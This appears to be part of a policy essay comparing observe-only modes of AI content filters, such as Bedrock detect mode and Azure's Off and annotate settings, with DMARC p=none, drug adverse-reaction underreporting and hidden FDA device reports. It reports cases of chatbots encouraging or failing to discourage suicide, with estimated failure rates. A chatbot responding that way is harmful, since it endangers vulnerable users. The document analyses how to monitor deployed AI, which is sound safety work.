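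Websites have a similar tool called Content Security Policy. A site gives each visitor's browser a list of places from which its pages may load scripts. The browser then blocks scripts that an attacker inserts from elsewhere. In report-only mode, the browser runs everything but reports whatever the list would have blocked. *Complex Security Policy?*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, used archived copies of 10,000 popular sites and found that 449 tried a report-only policy that restricted content between 2012 and 2018. Of these, 130 (29%) went on to enforce a policy that restricted content, 86 enforced one only for other purposes, and 233 never enforced any.

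Some of the 233 may have ignored their reports. Others probably learned from them that blocking would break the site and sensibly gave up, which Roth and colleagues call failing gracefully. Airbnb, by contrast, started with report-only in November 2014, changed its policy hundreds of times and didn't settle on enforcing a limited list of sites until March 2018.

Anyone can send an email that appears to come from another organisation's address. A standard called DMARC lets the owner of a domain, the part of the address after the @, tell other mail servers what to do with messages that fail a check of the sender. The owner can ask them to reject the messages, quarantine them as likely spam or, with the setting p=none, do nothing. A separate entry in the DMARC record asks the servers to send reports, so the owner can turn blocking off and still ask for reports. A well-designed content filter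 would also keep the two settings independent.

Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, checked the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, the owners of 19,625 domains requested reports but did not consistently request quarantine or rejection. Eight months later, 1,257 of these domains had moved to at least quarantine and another 968 to full rejection, about 11% in total. Another 8,508 domains, or 15.5% of those with valid DMARC records, had neither protection nor reports. Their owners may have published the records because Google and Yahoo require large senders to have one and accept p=none.

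An earlier study, APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), found that the share of DMARC users with p=none fell from 67.7% to 55.5% in a year. Much of this improvement could have come from new adopters that chose blocking straight away, because the adoption rate rose by about 30% over the same period. For every 100 domains with DMARC at the start, there were about 130 a year later, so the number using p=none rose from roughly 68 to 72.

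Some domain owners who ask for reports don't get them all. Ashiq, Li and colleagues (2023), in *You've Got Report*, examined millions of domains and found that 49% of those with DMARC records were set up to request reports. Of these, 70% had the reports sent to an outside domain, usually a company that analyses them. In 26% of those cases, the outside domain had not published the permission it needed to receive them. Google and Yahoo sent reports without checking for this permission, but Amazon checked. An owner whose outside domain lacked the permission would see only part of the traffic and might not realise it.

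Google's *About DMARC reports* warns that the reports are difficult to read in raw form and that a domain owner may get hundreds a day. It recommends paying a specialist to analyse them.

The US government got much better results with a deadline. In October 2017 it ordered federal agencies to adopt DMARC. The order, CISA's *BOD 18-01*, gave them 90 days to set at least p=none and name at least one address to receive reports. The agencies also had to send copies to a central government office and move to full rejection within a year, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DHS Issues Binding Operational Directive on Enhancing Email and Web Security*. By the deadline, 851 of 1,144 federal domains (74%) had done so, SecurityWeek reported. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found that in a different set of domains rejection had risen from about 15% in January 2018 to 62%, while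 p=none had fallen from 37% to 10.9%.

The agencies' record shows that most owners can finish the job in a year when required to, so the 11% in eight months looks more like neglect than difficulty. It doesn't prove that the agencies read the reports more carefully, because they had no choice about blocking.

The worst case for observe-only modes is the 2013 breach at Target, an American retailer, in which thieves stole 40 million card numbers. Target had software that could detect malicious programs and delete them automatically, but its security team had turned off the deletion, in effect choosing detection without blocking. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) quotes the security chief of an aircraft maker that used the same product, who said that turning off deletion was not unusual.

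Target's detection worked during its 2013 data breach, but the security team did not react. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies largely on press reports, describes urgent alerts each time the thieves installed the program for moving the stolen data out. They began installing it on November 30, and the data began to leave on December 2, so the team had about two days after the first alert to prevent the theft. Target told Congress that it learned of the theft on December 12, when the Justice Department called.

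AI platforms make it easy to repeat this mistake. When Amazon introduced detect mode, a consultant at the Japanese cloud company Classmethod tested it by adapting one of Amazon's sample programs たかくに (2025), in *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の検出アクションで Detect モードが利用可能になりました*. The sample printed the guardrail's findings only if the guardrail had intervened, which it never does in detect mode. The model answered the test prompt normally while the guardrail recorded an insult with high confidence, and the consultant could see that record only because he or she had added lines to print the whole response. A deployer that switched from blocking to detect mode without changing such a program would pay for scores it never saw.

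People can use scores without blocking, but they often don't. Expecting them to is reasonable when a deployer has assigned someone to read the scores, given that person time and decided what will happen after a bad finding, but is mostly wishful otherwise. A provider can help by changing its defaults. Report URI, a company that sells security monitoring, found in 2026 that 51.4% of DMARC records were still set only to monitor, and that some of the decade's biggest improvements in web security came when infrastructure companies changed what was on by default. Google could do the same for Gemini by making BLOCK_NONE the default instead of OFF. Many more deployers would then get scores, but each would still have to find someone to read them.

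### What scoring costs

In たかくに's Bedrock test, the guardrail took 184 milliseconds to check the prompt and 200 to check the response, almost 0.4 seconds in total for a request with a recorded latency of 3.3 seconds. Each check also used one unit of the guardrail service, even though the text was short and the guardrail blocked nothing. The times come from a single request, but they are about twice the upper end of Microsoft's estimate for its own guardrails.

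Most of the delay is avoidable. A filter that blocks has to finish before the user sees the answer, but a score that won't block anything can be computed later. A deployer on Bedrock could save the text and send it to a guardrail afterwards, which would add no delay but would require storing the text for a while. It could also score a random tenth of requests, which would cut the bill by 90% and still give a fair estimate of how common high scores are.

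Reviewing the scores will probably cost more than producing them. If a clinic's assistant gets 40 high scores a day and each takes three minutes to check, that adds two hours of work a day. The clinic could reduce this by checking only the assistant's high-scoring responses, since it expects patients to describe injuries and is mainly worried about what the assistant tells them. An insurer could read a random sample each week, because it is looking for faults that affect many letters. A crisis service can't use either method to save money, because it needs to score every message as it arrives and have someone look at the high scores immediately.

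## How much harm voluntary reports miss

A deployer without scores has to wait for complaints, a method called passive surveillance that drug regulators have depended on for decades. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient should tell a national agency, and in Switzerland and Germany patients can report too. Underreporting is the share of harms that are never reported to the agency.

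### Counting what nobody reported

Researchers can't tell from the reports alone how many harms went unreported, so they have to count the harms another way. They choose a group of patients, such as everyone admitted to one hospital over six months, and look for drug reactions in all of them, for example by reading their records. Then they check how many of those reactions were reported to the agency. If they find 50 reactions and only 3 were reported, underreporting is 94%.

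The best-known estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which collected 37 studies from 12 countries. The median underreporting rate was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%. Rates were about the same in general practices and hospitals.

Doctors usually fail to report even serious drug reactions. In general practice, they reported these somewhat more often than other reactions. The median under-reporting rate across five studies there was 80% for serious or severe reactions, against 95% for all reactions. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. In another 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

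The 94% figure is a median, so half of the studies found at least that much underreporting. Paudyal, Al-hamid and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions to improve spontaneous adverse drug reaction reporting*, present it as a maximum when they write that "up to 94%" of reactions go unreported. The figure is also unreliable for estimating the number of reactions from the number of reports. If 94% of reactions go unreported, there are about 17 reactions for each report, compared with fewer than 6 at 82% and 50 at 98%. So 100 reports could mean about 560 reactions or 5,000, and many studies found rates outside even that range. The rate may also differ between drugs, as *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* warns, so two drugs with the same number of reports may not be equally safe.

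The researchers' own count can also be wrong. Underreporting looks lower than it is if they miss reactions, and higher if they include doubtful cases.

Newer figures from Switzerland are no better, although Swiss law requires professionals to report serious reactions. *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* cites a 2023 study which found that over eight years the regulator received reports of 5% of hospital admissions caused by drug reactions, and 12% of those in which the patient died in hospital.

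In *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026) searched for unreported cases at four Swiss hospitals, which had together sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year. Swiss hospitals give every diagnosis a standard code, and some codes mean that a drug caused the illness. The team used these codes to filter about 23,500 admissions, read 814 of the records and stopped when it had confirmed 200 cases. Reaching that number took six months of admissions at three hospitals and two months at the fourth.

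Weber and colleagues estimate that the four hospitals admit roughly 500 such patients a year. Eighteen reports would be less than 4% of that, and some of the 18 were for other kinds of reaction. But 56 of the 200 cases were acute poisonings, including overdoses, which a doctor may not think of as drug reactions. If poisonings are excluded, the hospitals would still have reported only about 5% of the remaining patients.

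The codes come from what doctors wrote in the patient's record, so in nearly all of these cases a doctor had recognised the harm and written it down but not reported it. The search would have missed any reaction that no doctor connected to a drug.

### Why people who see a harm don't report it

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies, mostly surveys, from 36 countries. They sorted the answers using a list of reasons that a researcher named Inman had proposed in 1976 as the "seven deadly sins" of not reporting, with later additions. These were some of the most common:

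| Reason for not reporting | Studies that found it (of 65) | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 56 | 38% |
| Lack of time, interest or motivation | 55 | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe, or their serious reactions already known | 30 | 29% |
| Reluctance to report a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
| Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was the cause | 22 | 34% |
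| No reporting form to hand | 22 | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |
| Belief that one report makes no difference | 18 | 24% |

The middle column counts studies, so it doesn't mean that 86% of professionals don't know how to report. The answers are also self-reported, and it is easier to admit being busy than fearing a lawsuit. None of the studies described the people who didn't answer, who may well be the ones who never report anything.

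Still, *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a survey in which only 43% of general practitioners knew they had a duty to report. Lack of time is a more doubtful excuse than lack of knowledge, at least for specialists. In the Swiss study, collecting the details of a confirmed case and sending the report took a median of eight minutes. But a doctor at the end of a shift still has to find that time, and isn't rewarded for reporting.

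Most of these reasons would also apply to the staff of a company that uses AI. Suppose a claims handler at the insurer notices that a draft letter blames a robbery victim. She doesn't know whether the model wrote that or a colleague added it, and nobody has told her where to report such problems. She fixes the letter and doesn't report it.

### What raises reporting

Training probably leads health professionals to report more adverse drug reactions. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 15 studies with about 62,000 participants. Five tested an education session combined with a reminder card and a reporting form. Professionals who got this sent 3 times as many reports as those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 5.90). The ratio was 3.3 for serious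 reactions, 4.7 for unexpected ones and 8.7 for reactions to new drugs, though only two studies measured reactions to new drugs.

Shalviri and colleagues rate this evidence as low certainty. They give the same rating to the one study of adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form, which found that reports doubled. The evidence on emails, financial incentives and a link to the reporting form in the patient's electronic record was too weak for them to tell whether these work.

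A hospital that tripled its reporting, from 6% of its reactions to 18%, would still miss 82%. The gains may also fade. Paudyal and colleagues describe a Portuguese trial of telephone calls and workshops for pharmacists in which the effect declined over time.

None of the 15 studies in the Cochrane review counted false reports, which matters most where people have something to gain from reporting. In a Chinese study that Paudyal and colleagues include, rewards and penalties raised the number of reports by 855%, but some of those reports may not have seemed worth sending otherwise.

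Only one of the 28 studies in Paudyal and colleagues' review was aimed at patients. A newer study suggests that researchers were wrong to overlook them. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* (Alruwaili, Abu-Huwaij and Khaleel, 2026) describes a 200-bed Saudi hospital whose pharmacy put a QR code linking to a reporting form on about 6,000 medicines a month. The hospital also trained its staff and sent volunteers to a shopping centre and a park. Reports rose from 11 in the four months before to 156 in the four months after, and a third of the later reports came from patients and the public. The study had no control group, and four months is too short to know whether people would keep scanning the codes.

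A deployer could easily copy the QR code by putting a report button next to every answer. It should do so whatever it decides about scoring, because some users will catch harms that the classifier misses. But the additional reports may not be about serious harms. In the European database, much of the growth in reports since 2012 seems to have come from members of the public reporting reactions that weren't serious.

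### How an AI harm gets into a database

AI has no equivalent of the national drug agencies' reporting systems. In December 2025 the US had no central database for AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), although it has long had such databases for aviation and medical devices. Private groups and an intergovernmental organisation have built AI incident databases that get nearly all their cases from the news.

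The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom read about an incident in an article and submit it for editors to check. By 2026 it held 1,460 incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the seven most active submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents. If two or three of them stopped submitting, the count would fall and AI would appear to be getting safer even if it weren't.

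The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a larger database of incidents that AI models pick out of the news. It held 9,218 entries, but some are duplicates, because articles about the same event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart.

The news is a narrow source of incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that the media prefer surprising or controversial cases, and that only a very small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the AI Incident Database, almost all of them in English. Big companies also get more attention than small ones. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI had more incidents than any company listed with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. A clinic whose chat assistant gives terrible advice is unlikely to appear in any of these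 databases.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass to enter the incident database, and the insurer's letter to the shop worker could fail at any of them. Somebody has to notice that the letter is harmful and realise that AI wrote it. A record has to survive and reach someone willing to publicise it. The story then has to reach the database, and the editors have to decide that it fits their definition of an incident. If half of the cases that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 2 in 100 would enter the database.

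### An estimate for one kind of harm

Nobody has searched a defined group of AI users for harms and checked how many of those harms reached a reporting system, as the 37 studies Hazell and Shakir reviewed did for drugs. The nearest attempt is by Mengesha and colleagues, who asked how often, in the US, a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in a conversation where the user had sought support.

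They removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's results, which left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two in 2024 and six in 2025, plus several entries about safety tests and general warnings. They then estimated the true number of conversations at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The estimate by Mengesha and colleagues starts from OpenAI's statement in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all US chatbot users, whose number they put at 34 million a week at the start of 2024 and 243 million by the end of 2025. From test results OpenAI had published, they also worked out that its models responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, then 20%, then 8%.

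The 4 million figure is probably too high, perhaps by a lot. OpenAI took those failure rates from conversations it described as challenging, and ChatGPT should fail less often in ordinary conversations about suicidal thoughts. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium and say the estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, which seems optimistic.

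Dividing six by 4 million also doesn't give a reporting rate, because most of the six were people who had hurt or killed themselves or had thought of it, while the 4 million are conversations in which the chatbot gave a bad answer. Nobody knows how many of those conversations led to an injury. But even if the 4 million estimate were a hundred times too high, the databases would contain almost none of the conversations with bad answers.

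The databases also can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AI Incident Database collected more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of these conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of conversations tripled. Although their estimate is open to criticism, they could make it only because OpenAI looked for signs of suicidal intent in its users' conversations, instead of waiting for complaints, and published what it found.

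### Who would report harm from an unfiltered product

With blocking off, end users often can't be relied on to report harm. Someone who has stolen a security tester's password and is using the model to break into computers has no reason to report it, because he got what he wanted. The same is true of a user who got sexual material about a real classmate from a fiction site. A suicidal caller may die before reporting a harmful response.

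The person harmed is often someone other than the user, and may never learn that a model was involved. The owner of the computers knows about the break-in but not about the tool. The classmate may never see the story. The shop worker sees his letter, but it has the insurer's name on it, so any complaint he makes will be about the insurer. A report button doesn't help any of them, since they never use the product.

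Voluntary reporting works particularly badly for children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, all of which came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. It includes no accounts from the children themselves. According to the study, slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, also rarely produce a single event that anyone would report.

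That leaves the deployer, which knows its product best but has good reasons not to report harm. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, writes that he had hoped companies would share their incidents but found after eight years that they mostly had not. He blames liability. A person who sues has to show harm, and the other side's lawyers would most like to find a company's honest account of what went wrong. A deployer that has turned its filter off has even more reason not to report, because it would have to admit that the filter was off. It may also fear that the provider will take the looser settings away.

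McGregor adds that many companies collect complaints and bug reports without calling them harms. These could be useful inside the company, but they depend on a customer noticing something, and they are no use to another deployer with the same faulty model.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The largest difference between drugs and AI products is that a clinician usually oversees a drug's use. The doctor knows which drug the patient took, often sees the patient again, is trained in what can go wrong and keeps a record. Most AI products have nobody in that role. The discharge summary tool at Imperial is an exception, because a physician reads each draft before signing it. Medicine's experience probably carries over quite well there, including the underreporting, since a busy physician will correct a mistake without telling anyone.

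The public may be better at reporting shocking answers from well-known chatbots than doctors are at reporting harm from drugs. A shocking answer is easy to screenshot and share, and a journalist can understand it at once, whereas slow liver failure is hard to show to others. Few of the harms in this section are as easy to recognize and share as a shocking answer.

Some AI harms, such as self-driving car crashes, are also much easier to count than others, such as bad answers in private conversations. US rules require companies to report certain self-driving car crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues count 1,021 such reports for 2025. A crash also leaves a damaged car and often a second driver who wants compensation.

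For these reasons, the 94% figure can't be used as an estimate of how much AI harm goes unreported. But the drug studies do show that trained professionals fail to report most of the harms they see, even though many have a legal duty to report and a form for doing so. Untrained users with neither are unlikely to do better, except in cases that make the news.

A deployer has one advantage over a hospital in measuring how much harm voluntary reports miss. Unlike a drug, a chat assistant can keep a transcript, and software can score all of it. A deployer that saves its letters and their scores could have someone read the high-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest, confirm which were harmful, and check how many of those had led to a complaint. If the reader confirmed 50 harmful letters and customers had complained about 2, complaints would have missed 96% of the harmful letters found.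 The deployer could then decide whether complaints alone were good enough.

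## Device reports that were exempted from the public database

Harms can also be hidden after someone reports them. From 1997 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some medical device makers leave certain injuries and malfunctions out of the reports that doctors could read. This is the closest historical parallel to Azure's Off setting, which requires Microsoft's approval and removes both the scores and the blocking.

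### The duty to report

A device maker must tell the FDA when it learns that one of its products may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the malfunction would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024) gives the usual deadline as 30 calendar days. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, most of them about malfunctions.

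The FDA publishes these reports, without confidential details, in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which it planned to move to a new system in 2026. A report can include the brand, the model, the type of problem and a written account of what happened. A surgeon whose instrument jams can check whether other hospitals have had the same trouble. But FDA's *MDR Data Files* warns that the reports can't establish how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and the FDA doesn't know how often people use each device.

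### Two decades of spreadsheets

Under the exemption, called Alternative Summary Reporting, a maker could ask to stop filing individual reports about a well-known problem with a particular device and send the FDA a summary instead, usually every quarter. From October 1999, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*, each event had its own line in the summary. The files that the FDA later released give the model, the date the maker learned of the event and a code for the problem, but have no column for a written account. Makers still had to report deaths individually, with a narrow exception for some heart valves.

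The FDA had a sensible reason for the exemptions. In Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed the programme, said that about 15 people were reviewing the thousands of reports that arrived each month. Many were so similar that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet, a reviewer could quickly look for a new problem or a sudden increase in an old one.

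None of this required the FDA to keep the spreadsheets from the public. The agency later explained that their format didn't fit MAUDE, but it could have published them elsewhere, as it eventually did. Kessler said the list of exempted devices had been public at the start, and that he didn't know why it no longer was.

Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the FDA had granted 108 exemptions to individual makers since 1997. According to Kaiser Health News, makers filed 431,000 exempted reports in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017. Lupkin (2019), in *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database*, put the total at 5.7 million incidents when the FDA released the records. The FDA describes the files as containing more than six million records, but some of those update earlier ones, so 5.7 million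 is probably closer to the number of events.

In the first nine months of 2018, the FDA accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports under the programme, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. A "well-known" problem was one the FDA already understood, and it could still be serious.

Few people outside the agency knew that reports were missing from the public database. Even Robert Califf, who was deputy commissioner and then commissioner of the FDA between 2015 and 2017, told Kaiser Health News that he had never heard of the programme. Neither had the leading device experts at the ECRI Institute, which advises hospitals on dangerous equipment, or a biomedical engineer who regularly scanned the FDA's public reports and helped hospitals decide which equipment to buy. People who didn't know about the gap could not allow for it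 and had no reason to request the missing records, a process that could take up to two years.

### Surgical staplers

A surgical stapler cuts and seals tissue at the same time, often through a small opening in the body. If it cuts a large blood vessel without sealing it, the patient can bleed to death within minutes.

Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. These surgeons knew of individual cases, but they could not tell from the public record that the problem was common.

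In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions. The FDA told Kaiser Health News that it had received nearly 10,000 more malfunction reports that year through the exemption. The public database therefore had less than 1% of the total.

The gap was smaller over a longer period. Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* describes an FDA summary of nearly 110,000 malfunctions and injuries from 2011 to 2018, more than 56,000 of which had never been public. The total includes reports about both staplers and staples, which experts told the reporters were two names for the same problem. A surgeon who searched for both would have found about half of the reports, but one who searched only for staplers, as most people would after a stapler jammed, would have found almost none.

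The exemption also distorted the trend in the public data. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, reported 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Anyone looking only at MAUDE could have concluded that staples had become eleven times as dangerous. A deployer that turns scoring back on after a year will see a similar jump, and should compare the new scores with scores for a sample of old text before concluding that the model is the cause.

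The FDA had the stapler reports all along, but for years it did very little with them. In 2004 an FDA official, Lori Brown, published an article showing that manufacturers had filed more than 5,100 stapler reports in the first 28 months of the exemption. Staplers still stayed in the lowest-risk category, along with tongue depressors, until the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021).

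Publicity probably helped bring about that change. The FDA removed staplers from the exemption in February 2019, after months of questions from Kaiser Health News reporters and a month before the outlet published its investigation. The agency then warned doctors and called a meeting of outside experts, who recommended stricter regulation. A record that only one organisation can read is useful only if that organisation acts on it, and the FDA had millions of other reports to deal with.

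### The end of the exemption

In 2017, the FDA began requiring makers to file a public companion report with the number of events in each summary. In June 2019, it revoked the last exemptions, which 13 makers held for dental implants, defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019) dates the release of the old records to June 21.

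The FDA could release the reports because it had kept them, and people soon found uses for them. Kaiser Health News describes a retired doctor in California who decided to go ahead with a lawsuit against Covidien after learning about the hidden stapler reports.

Nobody could do the same with scores from a filter that was set to Off. The exempted device reports existed but were hidden from the public, while the filter never produced any scores. Unless the deployer or Microsoft had kept the text for another reason, a court would have nothing to look at.

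The FDA could also check whether makers were abusing the exemption. When a summary included an event that didn't qualify, the FDA asked the maker for more information and required an individual report if necessary. It revoked some exemptions because makers kept including such events. If a provider approves Off for a hospital's discharge notes and the hospital later uses the same setting for a public chatbot, the provider won't learn of it from the filter.

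However, each missing device report was a bigger loss than a missing violence score. A stapler report existed because somebody had seen a stapler fail. Most high violence scores at a hospital come from accurate descriptions of injuries, so ten thousand lost scores might include only a few that point to real harm.

### Late and incomplete reports

MAUDE remained incomplete after the exemption ended because makers often file late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) examined the first reports that makers filed about each event between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date the maker said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

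| Time from maker's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

In its press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the publisher, BMJ Group, opens by saying that makers failed to submit over 1.2 million reports by the deadline. That figure includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were definitely late by the makers' own dates. These late reports included 1,004 reports of deaths.

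Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) together filed more than half of the late reports, according to Schneider (2025) in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. The maker of one glucose monitor filed some reports about it on time throughout the study, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. These made up 7% of all late reports in the study. Until the recall, anyone watching MAUDE would have seen a steady flow of reports and no sign of the backlog.

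Everhart and colleagues could not tell why manufacturers reported late. Some may have withheld bad news, while others may have spent the time checking what had happened. The study also depends on manufacturers giving honest dates, and it cannot show whether the delays harmed anyone.

Submitted reports may still lack important details. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 MAUDE reports about devices that use AI and found that the amount of missing information in four key fields varied widely. A reader can at least see that a field is blank, unlike a report that the maker hasn't sent.

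A deployer's software can avoid these delays by saving each score as the filter produces it. But if the deployer summarises its scores for the provider, it can report late or leave things out, just as a device maker can. A provider that wants reliable counts should produce them itself from the filter, at least where the customer's privacy terms allow.

### Rules that filter exemptions could borrow

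In 2018 the FDA started a replacement, Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting, which still spares manufacturers from filing thousands of near-identical reports. They can instead summarise malfunctions quarterly, within a month of each quarter's end. Every summary appears in MAUDE and must describe the problem and what the manufacturer's investigation found. FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* calls public openness a key principle.

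The FDA attached conditions to the programme, and most of them would work for a deployer that has turned blocking off:

| Condition for device makers | Equivalent for a deployer |
|---|---|
| Report every death and serious injury individually | Report every confirmed serious harm individually, even in a category where blocking is off |
| Report the first malfunction of a new type individually | Have someone read the first high scores of a kind the product hasn't produced before |
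| File a separate summary for each brand, model and problem, with the number of events | Count scores separately for each model version and category, and for prompts and responses |
| During a reportable recall, report each related malfunction individually until the recall ends | While fixing a fault, have someone read every high-scoring response from that feature |
| If a summarised malfunction turns out to have injured someone, report it individually and reduce the summary's count | If a reviewer confirms a serious harm, move it from the summary to an individual report so that nobody counts it twice |
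| Return to individual reports if the FDA requires it | Turn blocking back on if the provider withdraws its permission |

The number of events matters because a single report can cover many. Under a different exemption, makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file what looked like one injury report with a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 injuries attached. MAUDE now has a field for the number of events in a report. In 2023, according to FDA figures, 109 reports about staplers for internal use covered 181 events, so counting only reports would have missed 40% of the events.

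MAUDE also has a field for the exemption number. FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* explains that the number helps readers identify reports filed under exemptions, which the FDA still grants in some cases. A deployer could similarly save the name of the guardrail with each score. Someone reviewing the scores a year later would then know which requests had blocking turned off and which had no scoring.

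The most useful lesson for providers may be that customers should not need approval for a setting that keeps the records. Makers of eligible devices can start filing summaries of malfunctions without applying, because the FDA will still see what happens. Kaiser Health News counted more than 5,600 eligible device types, including cardiac stents and mechanical heart valves, and one critic called this a retreat from oversight. But makers can summarise only malfunctions this way, and the programme does not let them hide any. Microsoft requires the same approval for annotate as for Off, although annotate keeps the scores. It could let any customer use annotate for the four main categories and require approval only for Off. Companies could then easily stop false alarms without losing their records.

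Some of the FDA's rules would not transfer well to AI. The FDA generally waits two years before letting makers summarise malfunctions of a new type of device, and many AI models would be obsolete by then. A few weeks of blocking or close review after each major model change would make more sense. Publishing every summary would also be excessive for a hospital's internal tool or a small fiction site, where even the counts might reveal something about the users. For those deployers, it would usually be enough for the person responsible for safety to see the counts and for the provider to know whether scoring is on.

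## Passive and active surveillance compared

Passive surveillance relies on somebody noticing a harm and deciding to report it, as when a doctor reports a drug reaction or a manufacturer reports a jammed stapler. It is still passive when the law requires the report, since people can't report a harm they haven't noticed. In active surveillance, investigators choose a group of people and look for harm in all of them, including those who seem fine.

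The two methods differ in who starts a record, whom the records cover, and whether anyone knows the denominator, which is the number of people exposed to a product or the number of requests made to it. Ten heart attacks in a month would be alarming among 1,000 users of a drug but unremarkable among a million. An agency with only the ten reports can't tell whether the number is alarming.

Four sources of data about AI harm compare as follows:

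| Source | Who starts a record | Whom it covers | Does anyone know the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | A user who notices a problem and bothers to write | Only the users who complain | The deployer does, but outsiders usually don't |
| Deployer reports | An employee who decides to tell the provider or a public database | Users of the deployers that report | Only if the deployer includes its number of requests |
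| Provider abuse monitoring | The provider's software | Traffic that the provider checks for misuse | The provider should, but the deployer usually doesn't |
| Scoring of all traffic | The filter, on every request | Everyone whose requests the filter scored | Yes, if the deployer also counts the requests the filter missed |

Complaints and deployer reports are passive surveillance, while scoring all traffic is active. Abuse monitoring is harder to classify because the provider searches systematically, but only for misuse. Microsoft's reviewers read a sample of a customer's traffic only when something looks suspicious, so the sample can't show how common a problem is.

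An insurer can't work out its rate of bad letters from complaints, even if it knows how many letters it sent. If it gets 4 complaints about 10,000 letters, it still doesn't know how many bad letters drew no complaint.

### How the active systems work

Sentinel, the FDA's main active surveillance system for drugs, runs mostly on insurance claims. When an American fills a prescription or goes to the hospital, the insurer gets a bill that lists the drug or the diagnosis. The bill arrives whether or not a doctor suspects the drug caused the illness, so Sentinel doesn't depend on doctors reporting their suspicions, which they rarely do.

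Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes how the FDA gets an answer from these bills:

1. Each insurer converts its records to a common format, so that a heart attack looks the same in every insurer's files. The files stay with the insurer.
2. The operations centre, which runs the system for the FDA, sends the insurers a program that asks one question, such as how many new users of a drug got a serious infection.
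3. Each insurer runs the program on its own files and sends back summary results.
4. The centre combines the results and reports to the FDA.

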